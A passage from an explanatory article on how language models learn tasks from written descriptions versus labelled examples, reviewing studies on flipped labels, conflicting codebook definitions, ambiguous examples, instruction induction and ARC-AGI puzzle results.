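A specific note might say that a message must request a payment to go into folder A, and that the other relevant fact is whether it concerns travel. Folder A then takes either the payment requests that concern travel or those that don't. Any sorted payment request shows which rule applies, whichever folder it went into. Half of all messages are payment requests, so two random examples are enough three times out of four, and one well-chosen example always is. Ideally, the note was worth 3.7 sorted messages by itself and 11.4 when the prompt also contained two. With reasoning, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol got 9.9 and 9.5 messages'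 worth from the note with two examples.

Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol had an effective sample size of 13.5, which seems better than ideal, but its error was almost five times the ideal error. The note looked valuable because the model learned so slowly from sorted messages, so an effective sample size means little unless the error is reported with it.

The wording of uncertainty also mattered. When the number-guessing prompt said the mean was "about" some value, "give or take" some amount, Haiku 5.5 mostly repeated that value, even in replies where it reasoned. It did much better when the prompt called the amount a standard error. Repeating the value isn't strictly wrong, since "give or take" doesn't define a distribution, but people do write that way.

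Warnings have the same problem. In one version, the prompt gave a 50% chance that the description was wrong and, for that case, listed the mean only as "unknown". GPT-6 Sol stayed at 50% almost regardless of the examples. When the prompt instead gave the range of possible means, 90% of its replies were within 2 of the ideal answer. A note that "this policy may be out of date" likewise leaves out which policies might have replaced it.

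These tasks are small and artificial, and the theory treats a description as either wholly right or wholly irrelevant. A real policy page may be right about refunds and wrong about exchanges. The shop can't calculate c or p for its own instructions, but it can still measure how many examples they are worth. It can add examples to a prompt without the instructions until that prompt does as well on a set of labelled messages as a prompt with them.

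### Other exchange rates

Earlier estimates of how many examples a written description is worth range from below zero to several thousand, largely because they compared different things. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, studied fine-tuning, in which the examples change the model's weights. They trained RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million weights, in two ways. In the first, they added a generic layer that sorts inputs into categories. In the second, they put each input in a prompt with a blank to fill, such as a question about a passage to be answered "Yes" or "No".

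They then measured how many fewer training examples the prompt version needed to reach the same accuracy, averaged over a range of accuracies. It needed about 3,500 fewer on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 fewer on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it needed about 420 more.

Much of the saving had little to do with describing the task. When Le Scao and Rush replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, the MNLI prompt still saved about 3,400 examples. Different wordings of the prompt seldom made a clear difference. The advantage probably came in large part from having the model fill in a blank, which it had already learned to do, instead of training a new layer. Few-shot prompting never needs a new layer, so these rates don't apply to it.

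Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, also changed the weights but put the description in the training data. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights on the code of short arithmetic functions, then asked it for the functions' outputs without showing the code again. Training on one function's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of running it.

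The rate excludes a large, one-time stage of training, in which the model had to learn how code relates to results from the code and worked runs of 100 other functions. Without that stage, the model learned little or nothing from the code of a new function. Even with it, accuracy on new functions was 37%, and putting the code in the prompt was more reliable.

Another experiment by Cook and colleagues is closer to the shop's problem of unrepresentative examples. They taught GPT-4o ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet, using worked examples in which some shifts were far too common. The model did worse on the rarer shifts. Training on program code for the ciphers made its performance more even across shifts. Training on both the code and the skewed examples worked best, with the code supplying the general rule and the examples giving practice in applying it.

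Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, left the weights alone. They gave GPT-4.1 100 or 150 worked examples of a reasoning task and had it write a summary of what it would need to know for the hard ones. The final prompt contained this cheat sheet and two examples to show the format. Over eight tasks, the average results were:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Length in tokens (word pieces) |
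|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |

The cheat sheet kept about three-quarters of the gain from the extra examples in a twentieth of the space. This shows that a written description can convey most of the useful information in the examples, but the cheat sheet was made from those examples, so somebody still has to collect and label them first. Honda and colleagues also chose the eight tasks because many examples beat a few on them. On three mathematics and science tests, GPT-4.1 gained nothing from the extra examples.

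The method did poorly on a task in which the model has to say whom a pronoun like "they" refers to, or answer "ambiguous" if logic doesn't settle it. The cheat sheet had encouraged the model to use common sense, so it picked a likely person when the right answer was "ambiguous". Because the sheet was in plain English, Honda and colleagues could find the bad advice, delete it and add an instruction not to use outside knowledge. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

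## Controlled experiments: changed labels and conflicting definitions

In an ordinary prompt, the description, the examples and the everyday meaning of the label names all support the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. To find out, experimenters keep the texts fixed, change the labels or the definitions so that these sources conflict, and check which source the model's answers match.

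The shop could try this with four versions of its prompt:

| Labels in the examples | "I want a refund, this broke after a day" | "Thanks, it arrived on time" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | refund request | other |
| Random | a coin flip decides | a coin flip decides |
| Flipped | other | refund request |
| Unrelated | foo | bar |

Random labels contain no rule, so a model that still sorts new messages correctly is relying on its training. Flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the names mean. Labels such as "foo" and "bar" mean nothing on their own, so the model has to work out from the examples which kind of message each one marks.

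### Random labels and a disputed average

Min and colleagues gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the task's own list. They tested six models on 26 datasets, getting answers from each model in two ways. Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification, but in multiple choice it kept 97% of its gain from the examples.

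They concluded that the models mostly took the rule from training, and that examples may therefore not work for a task whose rule the model hasn't already learned.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages concealed large differences between datasets. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. They repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results:

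```
accuracy  =  b0  +  b1 × (percentage of examples with correct labels)
```

The slope b1 averaged about 0.31, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. In a task with two labels, random labels are right half the time, so the slope implies a loss of about 15 points. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

Some of the disagreement came from differences in method. Min and colleagues' main figures included results from a technique that calculates how probable the input is given each label, instead of how probable each label is given the input. Yoo and colleagues found that this technique makes labels matter less, as does a more detailed task description. They also found that the slope was lowest on tasks where the model barely did better than guessing. Wrong labels can't lower accuracy much on those tasks, so some of the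 apparent insensitivity to labels was due to the model's poor performance.

Wrong labels can also hurt performance for a reason unrelated to the rule. If nine in ten examples are labelled "other", randomising the labels makes "refund request" look far more common than it is. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels on lopsided datasets, the slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX. The models did use information in the labels, but how much depended heavily on the task.

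### Larger models and flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test than random ones because the model has to go against the meaning of the label words. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using six two-label tasks with 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%.

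Small models hardly changed their answers. The larger text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. Flipped labels could lower the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models toward chance, but none fell clearly below it, as they would have if they had reversed most of their answers.

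Larger models also did better with the labels "foo" and "bar". Some tasks needed a very large model. For example, when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM did better than guessing only at 540 billion parameters.

Instruction training made PaLM better at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for, by 9.6 points at the smallest size, but worse at following flipped labels. When labels were flipped, the accuracy of the instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, measured against the original labels, never fell below chance, while plain PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Flan's training used ordinary label names, which probably taught the model to rely on their usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation. It found that training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability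 to follow flipped labels, even though that training included no flipped labels.

Later tests make model size look less decisive. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned flipped labels from examples, including some with under 1.5 billion weights. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), by contrast, small models matched the inverted labels on about 52% of film reviews, roughly what guessing would give. The model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) could reverse the labels of financial news, but it needed substantially more examples to do so than to take on a persona.

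A user who wants an unusual convention can add a written prompt to the examples. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that adding certain prompts to examples with flipped labels improved results on several datasets.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that the conflicting results came from two different abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and label names, then does it as it learned to in training. In task learning, the model picks up a new link between inputs and labels from the example pairs.

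They measured recognition and learning separately on 16 datasets, with models from 350 million to 175 billion weights. To test recognition alone, they kept the ordinary label names but assigned them to the examples at random. To test learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these for each query because even "0" is slightly associated with "negative".

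Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight randomly labeled examples, beat guessing by about 10 points. When meaningless numbers replaced the labels, accuracy started low and rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with these numbers as with correct, meaningful labels. Accuracy rose less steeply for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for classifying sentiment, which is easier.

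This accounts for much of the dispute, because Min and colleagues worked mostly with models of 13 billion weights or fewer and 16 examples, a setting in which models rely mainly on recognizing the task. It also suggests that a model has to learn the shop's private convention about store credit from the examples, and that more examples and a more capable model both help.

But learning a new name is easier than learning a new category. A model that answers "1" for favourable film reviews and "2" for unfavourable ones may have recognised sentiment and then worked out which number stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that their test of learning could partly measure "an advanced form" of recognition.

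### Definitions under the wrong names

This distinction matters to political scientists because their codebooks define words like "protest" in particular ways, and two projects may define the same word differently. If a model applies the meaning of "protest" it learned in training instead of the codebook's definition, its labels can match human labels most of the time and still measure the wrong thing.

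Halterman and Keith tested this in *Codebook LLMs* (2024) by swapping the label names in a codebook while leaving the definitions unchanged. Both models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did worse than with the original names. In one comparison, removing the definitions and keeping only the label names improved the score.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, turned the idea into a fuller audit, using three collections of human-labelled political texts:

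- American news reports of protests, with categories such as rally and march.
- Reports of political violence in Pakistan, with 12 categories such as assassination and terrorism.
- Sentences from party platforms, sorted into 49 policy categories.

They moved every definition to a different label. If the definition of a rally now stands under "march", a model that applies the codebook should answer "march" for a rally. The answer "rally" would preserve the original mapping. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, labelled 1,000 texts from each collection under ten such rearrangements, with no examples in the prompt:

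| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original mapping | Another label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party platforms | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

The protest codebook has eight categories, so picking one at random would match the moved definition 12.5% of the time. Mistral's 10.8% is therefore no evidence that it used the definitions. On political violence, most answers matched neither mapping, which looks more like confusion than reliance on the old names.

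A larger model did only partly better. In a smaller test with 200 texts per collection and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the moved definitions for 24.5% of the protest reports and the same share of the violence reports. It never followed them for the party platforms, where it kept the original mapping 49.5% of the time.

Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and a Llama model with 8 billion weights on thousands of texts with their original human labels. Ordinary scores improved on all three collections, so they gave no sign of the problem. Under the rearranged codebooks, the trained models kept the original mapping even more often than before, by 5 to 29 points. They followed the definitions reliably more often in only one of the six cases, by 2 points.

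He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, found a similar split between accuracy and rule-following. Their task was to label what one political actor does to another, which requires fine distinctions. For an activist, announcing a hunger strike is labeled "threaten", staging it is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield".

They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of items given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of items deserving a label that get it). Averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, F1 was 0.457 with only the label names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for confusing cases. The models therefore made some use of the codebook, but reversing the order of its entries changed 21.2% of the answers, while overall accuracy barely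 changed.

When He and colleagues swapped the label names, F1 fell to between 0.064 and 0.191, depending on the kind of prompt. With neutral placeholders such as "LABEL_1", prompts containing the codebook still scored above 0.5. This suggests that the models could use a definition when the label name was neutral, but not when the name conflicted with it. However, parts of the prompts still contained the original names, which makes the contrast less clear. A model that followed those parts would have appeared to ignore the definitions.

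### When the examples contradict the definitions

A shop that changes its returns policy may update the instructions in its prompt but forget to update the examples. Mishra and colleagues created this situation by swapping two definitions in each codebook, such as those for assassination and terrorism. They then added examples to the prompt with either their old labels or labels changed to match the swap. The example texts and their order stayed the same.

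The results on political violence, in F1 averaged over the categories by size, were:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged definitions, no examples | 0.245 | 0.562 |
| Exchanged definitions, examples with old labels | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| Exchanged definitions, examples relabelled to match | 0.739 | 0.793 |
| Original definitions and original labels | 0.774 | 0.806 |

In the first three rows, an answer counts as right if it fits the exchanged definitions. The two categories together make up about half of the texts, so a model that applied the original definitions perfectly would get about half of its answers right.

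Relabelling the examples doubled F1 for both models and brought it close to the normal score. Llama had partly adapted to the exchanged definitions without examples, and adding examples with the old labels reduced its score from 0.562 to 0.392. The same examples improved Mistral's score, presumably because they helped with the other ten categories.

Relabelling also raised Mistral's F1 on the other two collections, from 0.221 to 0.567 on protests and from 0.415 to 0.529 on party platforms. The platform gain is smaller partly because the exchanged categories cover only about 18% of those texts. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition, Mistral scored between 0.02 and 0.03 with the old labels on the examples and between 0.49 and 0.70 with matching labels.

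They also tested the reverse conflict, keeping the original definitions but swapping the labels on the examples. Llama switched 79% of the texts it had previously placed in one of the two violence categories to the other. On party platforms, it switched only 9%. The models therefore didn't ignore the codebook, but how well it corrected misleading examples varied greatly between tasks.

The label names themselves also affected performance. With swapped definitions and outdated examples, replacing the names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's F1 on protests from 0.221 to 0.480. F1 on political violence rose only from 0.370 to 0.400, so the outdated examples were probably the main problem there.

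### Copying from the nearest examples

For each query, Mishra and colleagues used a separate program to search thousands of labelled texts for the ones most similar to the query, and put those in the prompt as examples instead of a fixed set chosen by hand. They used 8 examples for party platforms, 10 for protests and 20 for political violence.

A model could use such examples to understand the categories better, or it could simply copy the label that appears most often among them. To test how well copying alone would work, Mishra and colleagues used nearest-neighbour classification, which outputs the most common label among the same retrieved examples without a language model.

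| Method | Party platforms | Protests | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook only | 0.404 / 0.485 | 0.658 / 0.652 | 0.548 / 0.704 |
| Nearest examples only | 0.555 / 0.610 | 0.710 / 0.685 | 0.778 / 0.805 |
| Codebook and nearest examples | 0.551 / 0.570 | 0.677 / 0.639 | 0.774 / 0.806 |
| Codebook and two examples per category | 0.513 / 0.527 | 0.668 / 0.644 | 0.719 / 0.767 |
| Commonest label, no language model | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

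The figures are F1 scores under the original mapping, with Mistral-7B before the slash and Llama-3.3-70B after it. Adding the nearest examples to the codebook raised Mistral's score on political violence from 0.548 to 0.774. Copying the most common label gives 0.760, or 93% of that gain. The share ranged from 74 to 93% across two separate sets of texts each for party platforms and political violence. Mishra and colleagues left out protests because the gain there was too small for a meaningful ratio.

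A model can copy a label without understanding terrorism or assassination, so most of Mistral's improvement isn't evidence that it had learned a rule. Neither is its recovery after the relabelling. Swapping two labels throughout the examples and the answer key doesn't change how often the most-common-label method is right, so that method would still score 0.760, slightly above Mistral's 0.739.

Copying would be enough to explain Mistral's results, though this doesn't prove that Mistral was copying. It explains less of the larger model's gain. The same calculation, applied to Llama's scores in the table, shows that copying accounts for about 35% of its gain on party platforms and 55% on political violence.

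The models improved most on copying the most common label when the retrieved examples disagreed. On party platforms, when the two leading labels had nearly equal support, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time, while copying was right 28.9% of the time. When all eight examples had the same label, copying was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral only 83.1%. Reading the text and the codebook therefore seems to help most with borderline inputs.

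Retrieving the nearest examples also worked better than retrieving two from every category. On party platforms, Mistral scored 0.551 with the nearest eight examples and 0.513 with two from each of the 49 categories, or 98 in total. The nearest examples still did better on party platforms and political violence when both prompts had the same number of examples. Most of the 98 examples are irrelevant to any one sentence, whereas the nearest eight usually narrow the choice to about four labels.

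Choosing the nearest examples hurts performance on rare categories. For protest reports labelled "demonstration", the nearest examples included one with that label only 12% of the time. When every protest category counted equally, adding the nearest examples to the codebook lowered Llama's F1 from 0.480 to 0.411. Experiments on diversity can test whether a deliberately varied set avoids this.

In the table, the nearest examples alone outscored the codebook alone for both models on all three collections. This doesn't settle whether examples beat a description, because the examples came from pools of about 4,700 to 21,000 labelled texts, which most users don't have. Adding random examples from the same pools to the codebook gave Mistral a score of 0.396 on party platforms, no better than with the codebook alone, but raised its score on political violence from 0.548 to 0.635. He and colleagues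 drew their examples from the coding manual, and those examples without definitions scored 0.490, below the 0.574 for short definitions.

### New names and new boundaries

Mishra and colleagues exchanged label names as a diagnostic test. This is an unusual change to make to a codebook, and it leaves every category's content unchanged. The shop's decision about store credit instead keeps the name "refund request" and changes what counts as one. A model might fail to apply the label "terrorism" to an assassination but still apply a slightly wider definition of a refund.

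Halterman and Keith had tried a small change of this kind, adding a note to a category that it didn't apply to documents that discuss an elephant, and adding a sentence about elephants to some documents. To pass, a model had to drop the label only when both the note and the elephant sentence were present. Both models did poorly. One of them also labeled a sentence about education funding as welfare, although the codebook entry said "This category excludes education."

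Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez's *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested more realistic boundaries by asking nine models to identify toxic messages, sometimes with a definition borrowed from another dataset. Some borrowed definitions were broad, while others covered only attacks on groups such as a race or religion.

Narrow definitions lowered the share of messages the models flagged by 7 to 12 points, and broad ones raised it by 9 to 13 points. Average accuracy changed much less. It was 82.0% with the correct definition and between 76.4% and 82.6% with borrowed ones. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it was no help in detecting a wrong definition.

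Individual mistakes were harder to correct. When Casanova and colleagues added a definition or examples, models corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes they had made without either, and 20.8% of those made with over 90% confidence. Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect doubtful human labels, but the share corrected stayed below 50% for every model on a dataset designed to reduce one common labelling bias.

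Casanova and colleagues also asked each model for its own definition of the concept and measured how closely it matched the dataset's. Models with closer definitions tended to be more accurate, and the link was strongest when the prompt contained examples. The examples apparently didn't override the models' original definitions. Since this is a correlation, it can't show that those definitions caused the errors.

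None of these experiments includes a frontier model from 2026. Mishra and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion weights and limited replies in their retrieval tests to 30 tokens, too few for written reasoning. Casanova and colleagues included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 38.1% of its mistakes, GPT-4o-mini 35.7%, and the much smaller Mistral-Small-24B 44.2%, so greater size didn't reliably make a model easier to correct.

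Newer models may well handle these conflicts better. In Nguyen, Jiang and Kong's number-guessing task, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly detected contradictions between the examples and a description, provided they could reason first. Unlike numbers, though, words such as "protest" and "refund" have everyday meanings that compete with the meaning given in the prompt.

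## Controlled experiments: inferring the task from examples alone

Some prompts contain no task description and use bare symbols such as "0" and "1" as labels, so the model can infer the task only from the examples and its existing biases. Experimenters can test which task the model follows when the examples fit two, or whether it identifies the task when they fit only one.

### Examples that fit two tasks

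Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, wrote prompts in which two features of a text predicted its label equally well. In one, every text labelled "1" was a favourable film review and every text labelled "0" was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the labels could stand for either the reviewer's opinion or the subject. A favourable restaurant review shows which feature a model is using, because the model answers "1" if it goes by opinion and "0" if it goes by subject.

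Si and colleagues paired the usual task of each dataset, such as judging sentiment, with rival features, such as the length of the text or its final punctuation mark. They gave the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions, prompts with 16 examples, eight for each label. They tested both models on 1,200 texts for which the usual task and the rival feature gave different answers.

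Both models strongly favored sentiment over the competing features. Neither had a clear preference when the usual task was to detect toxic comments. The models differed most when the usual task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some of these prompts, the label could also indicate whether the text came from a government document or a work of fiction. GPT-3 labeled by source 88% of the time and text-davinci-002 only 29%, so the same ambiguous examples can convey different tasks to a model and its successor. Si and colleagues suspect that text-davinci-002's instruction training included similar tasks.

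They then tried to steer the models towards the rival feature, for instance by replacing half of the examples with ones that fitted only the rival. The figures below show how often the models followed it, averaged over all the datasets:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Half of the examples replaced with identifying ones | 65.5% | 51.6% |
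| Label names that hint at the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| A written instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| A short explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |

Eight examples that contradict the usual task would be enough for an ideal Bayesian learner to identify the intended feature, but text-davinci-002 followed that feature only about half the time when given them. An instruction worked slightly better with this model but did not help with GPT-3, which often followed instructions poorly.

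The averages combine very different results for different features. When the intended rule was whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not", examples that identified the rule moved text-davinci-002 only from 34.7% to 35.4%, while an instruction moved it to 63.4%. When the rule was whether the two sentences shared their words, the examples raised the figure from 39.2% to 51.9%, while the instruction lowered it slightly. Neither method was reliable for features that have little to do with meaning.

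### People and models on the same ambiguous prompts

A model that misreads an ambiguous prompt may do no worse than a person would. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models the same prompts from AmbiBench, a benchmark of six tasks. Every sentence in the benchmark has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place, so the label "X" could refer to either.

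In the first experiment, the prompt contained two examples that fit both tasks, followed by a query to which the tasks required different answers. When the instruction left out the category, people and the better models scored about 50%, which is all that the examples allow. The exception was a negation task, on which people got every answer right, presumably because "not" stood out to them. When the instruction named the category, people scored 100% on all but one task and text-davinci-003 came close. Most of the other models did poorly, including plain GPT-3.

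The second experiment withheld the category and supplied up to 20 random examples, with the correct answer appearing after each guess. The second example has an even chance of separating the two tasks, and so does every later one:

```
P(both tasks still fit after n examples)  =  1 / 2^(n − 1)
```

That is about 6% after five examples and 0.2% after ten, so an ideal learner soon makes no mistakes. Neither the models nor the 96 people, who each worked through one sequence of 20 examples, did this well. But text-davinci-002 was significantly more accurate than the people, who did about as well as two models that had not been trained on human feedback. Tamkin and colleagues warned against calling this result superhuman, since the participants may have been tired or distracted.

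Fine-tuning also taught plain GPT-3 this skill. After training on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, it matched text-davinci-002 on the other two and appeared to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so GPT-3 seems to have needed practice in choosing between rival tasks, not just practice with the question format.

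Tamkin and colleagues also tried a more practical case, in which an employee wants a model to write commands that create online storage folders for coworkers. The prompt has two examples. Both happen to be for people with Japanese names, and both put the folder in a data centre in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards, and the examples don't show whether the employee wants every folder in Japan or each folder near its owner.

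Text-davinci-002 sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region, and it chose another region far more often for typical white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example that paired a name from a group with a folder in Japan made the model almost perfect on other names from that group. The fix is easy once somebody notices the problem, but a real command may have a dozen settings, and any of them could be the same in both examples by accident.

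### Swapping in identifying examples

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give fuller results for their comparison of clear and ambiguous examples, including prompts with two and four examples. The figures show the two Qwen models' accuracy with ambiguous examples before the slash and with identifying examples after it:

| Task and model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
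|---|---|---|---|
| Country to sport, 30 billion weights | 12% / 18% | 15% / 41% | 16% / 56% |
| Country to sport, 235 billion weights | 27% / 42% | 27% / 54% | 20% / 60% |
| Company to person, 30 billion weights | 74% / 91% | 78% / 95% | 82% / 99% |
| Company to person, 235 billion weights | 71% / 94% | 71% / 93% | 65% / 85% |

On sports, both models improved a lot with more identifying examples but hardly changed with more ambiguous ones. The larger model scored higher with two identifying examples than with eight ambiguous ones. On people, two identifying examples were enough to score above 90%, and the gap between the two kinds of example stayed about the same as more were added. The larger model did worse with eight examples of either kind than with two. Each figure is based on roughly 170 prompts, so small differences mean little.

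Tong and colleagues ran a second experiment to isolate the effect of ambiguity, using a task that let them calculate how informative each example was. The task was to add, subtract or multiply two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 17. The example "0 and 0 give 0" fits all three operations. For other pairs, the three operations give different results, so a single example is nearly enough to identify the operation. The researchers trained small networks to infer the operation and varied the share of these identifying examples.

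The networks' average error in inferring the operation was 6.3% when the prompt consisted of eight identifying examples, and 13.2% when it had 32 examples, of which eight on average were identifying. An ideal learner's error on the longer prompts would have been below 0.03%, because the uninformative examples would not have reduced its accuracy. Some of the increase comes from prompts with fewer than eight identifying examples, but most of it probably comes from the uninformative ones. Large language models may be less affected than these tiny networks, but the result is a reason for the shop not to assume that 24 more ordinary messages are harmless.

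### Putting the inferred task into words

A user could check what a model has inferred by asking it to describe the task. Tamkin and colleagues tried this after showing models all 20 examples. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could sometimes name the withheld category, especially when it was religious leaders or proper nouns. They struggled to describe the other tasks, although they performed them well.

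Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, studied this ability on 24 simple tasks, such as making a noun plural or rewriting a sentence formally. They showed the model five examples, told it that a friend had produced the outputs by following an instruction, and asked it to complete the sentence "The instruction was".

One example is often too few to identify a task. If the input "The coffee is too hot" has the output "The, too, hot", the task could be to list the words containing the letter T or to list the words with three letters. The sentence "The tea was cold" would separate these rules, because only the second would include "was". Five examples usually removed the ambiguity, and in all but one of the tasks, at least four out of five people described the task correctly.

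To score a description, Honovich and colleagues gave it to InstructGPT without the examples and measured how well InstructGPT did the task on 100 new inputs. They called this execution accuracy. Scoring a description by how closely its wording resembles a human one gives some credit to empty phrases such as "Write an output for every input".

Descriptions by InstructGPT had an average execution accuracy of 43.6, against 66.4 for descriptions by people and 6.5 for those by the original GPT-3. Smaller versions of InstructGPT scored below 10. InstructGPT could not describe some tasks that it could do from examples. When the task was to give a word's opposite, 60% of its descriptions were "Reverse the input". A person might guess what this means, but InstructGPT spelled the words backwards when given that instruction.

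Execution accuracy can also overrate a description. InstructGPT often described the plural task as adding an "s" to each word. That is wrong for "life", yet the model that carried out the instruction still answered "lives" because it inferred the intended task. On the passive-voice task, a useless phrase from GPT-3, "The friend wrote the following output:", scored better than InstructGPT's descriptions because it happened to prompt InstructGPT to rephrase sentences in the passive. A user who reads the description avoids this problem if they notice what is missing from it.

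Later models write much more useful descriptions, such as the cheat sheets that GPT-4.1 wrote for Honda and colleagues. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 proposes several possible rules, each as an English sentence with a short program so that it can be checked. The system runs each program on the examples, gives more weight to rules that are brief and fit the examples, and asks GPT-4 for revisions when a new example arrives.

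They tested the system on 250 hidden rules for transforming lists, which people had also tried to work out. With only five proposals at a time, the system matched people in which rules were easy and which were hard more closely than an older program that searched up to 500,000 candidates. A language model on its own neither solved these problems nor matched the human results. They deliberately left out reasoning models, so the results provide little evidence about what the best models of 2026 can do unaided.

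### Puzzles with no written instructions

The best-known test of inferring a task from examples is ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. A puzzle usually has two to five examples, each a pair of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must construct its output grid cell by cell.

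LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, describe a puzzle whose input grids contain several shapes. In the output, one shape is red and the others are blue. A solver can work through the examples in order:

1. In the first example, the red shape is the rightmost one. It is also the odd one out, because its form is the least common in the grid. Either fact could be the rule.
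2. In the second example, the red shape is again both the rightmost and the odd one out, so both rules survive.
3. In the third example, the odd one out is no longer on the right, and it is still the red one. Only the rule about the least common shape fits all three.

Like the shop's friendly refund request, the third example removes an ambiguity. Without it, the puzzle would have two reasonable answers. The most common wrong answer among people who tried the puzzle was to colour the rightmost shape red.

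In tests of version 1 of ARC-AGI, LeGris and colleagues sampled ten answers per puzzle from two models with downloadable weights. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for people:

| Solver | Average accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning effort | 51.0% |
| People | 59.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 72.3% |
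| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% |

The three gpt-oss rows use the same examples and model weights and differ only in the amount of reasoning. Accuracy nearly tripled with more reasoning, so a failure with little reasoning is poor evidence that the examples were insufficient.

The most capable models now score close to the maximum on version 1. They are also much cheaper to run: OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle, and a year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12, largely because it made fewer parallel attempts. Models can also state many of the rules exactly. When LeGris and colleagues needed correct programs for 392 of the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working ones for 361, with five tries at each. However, these puzzles are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

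Version 2 has harder puzzles, and its evaluation sets contain only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set at $0.20 per puzzle. On December 4, 2026, the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85% and the winner had reached 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The progress came partly from test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle as it works. This can include changing the system's weights, so these scores don't measure few-shot prompting alone.

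ARC-AGI-3 drops the examples and puts the solver in an interactive game with no stated rules or goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, at a total cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What puzzle scores leave open

A solver is very unlikely to fill in a whole grid correctly by luck. High scores on private puzzles are therefore strong evidence that these systems can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, which some critics thought no AI could do.

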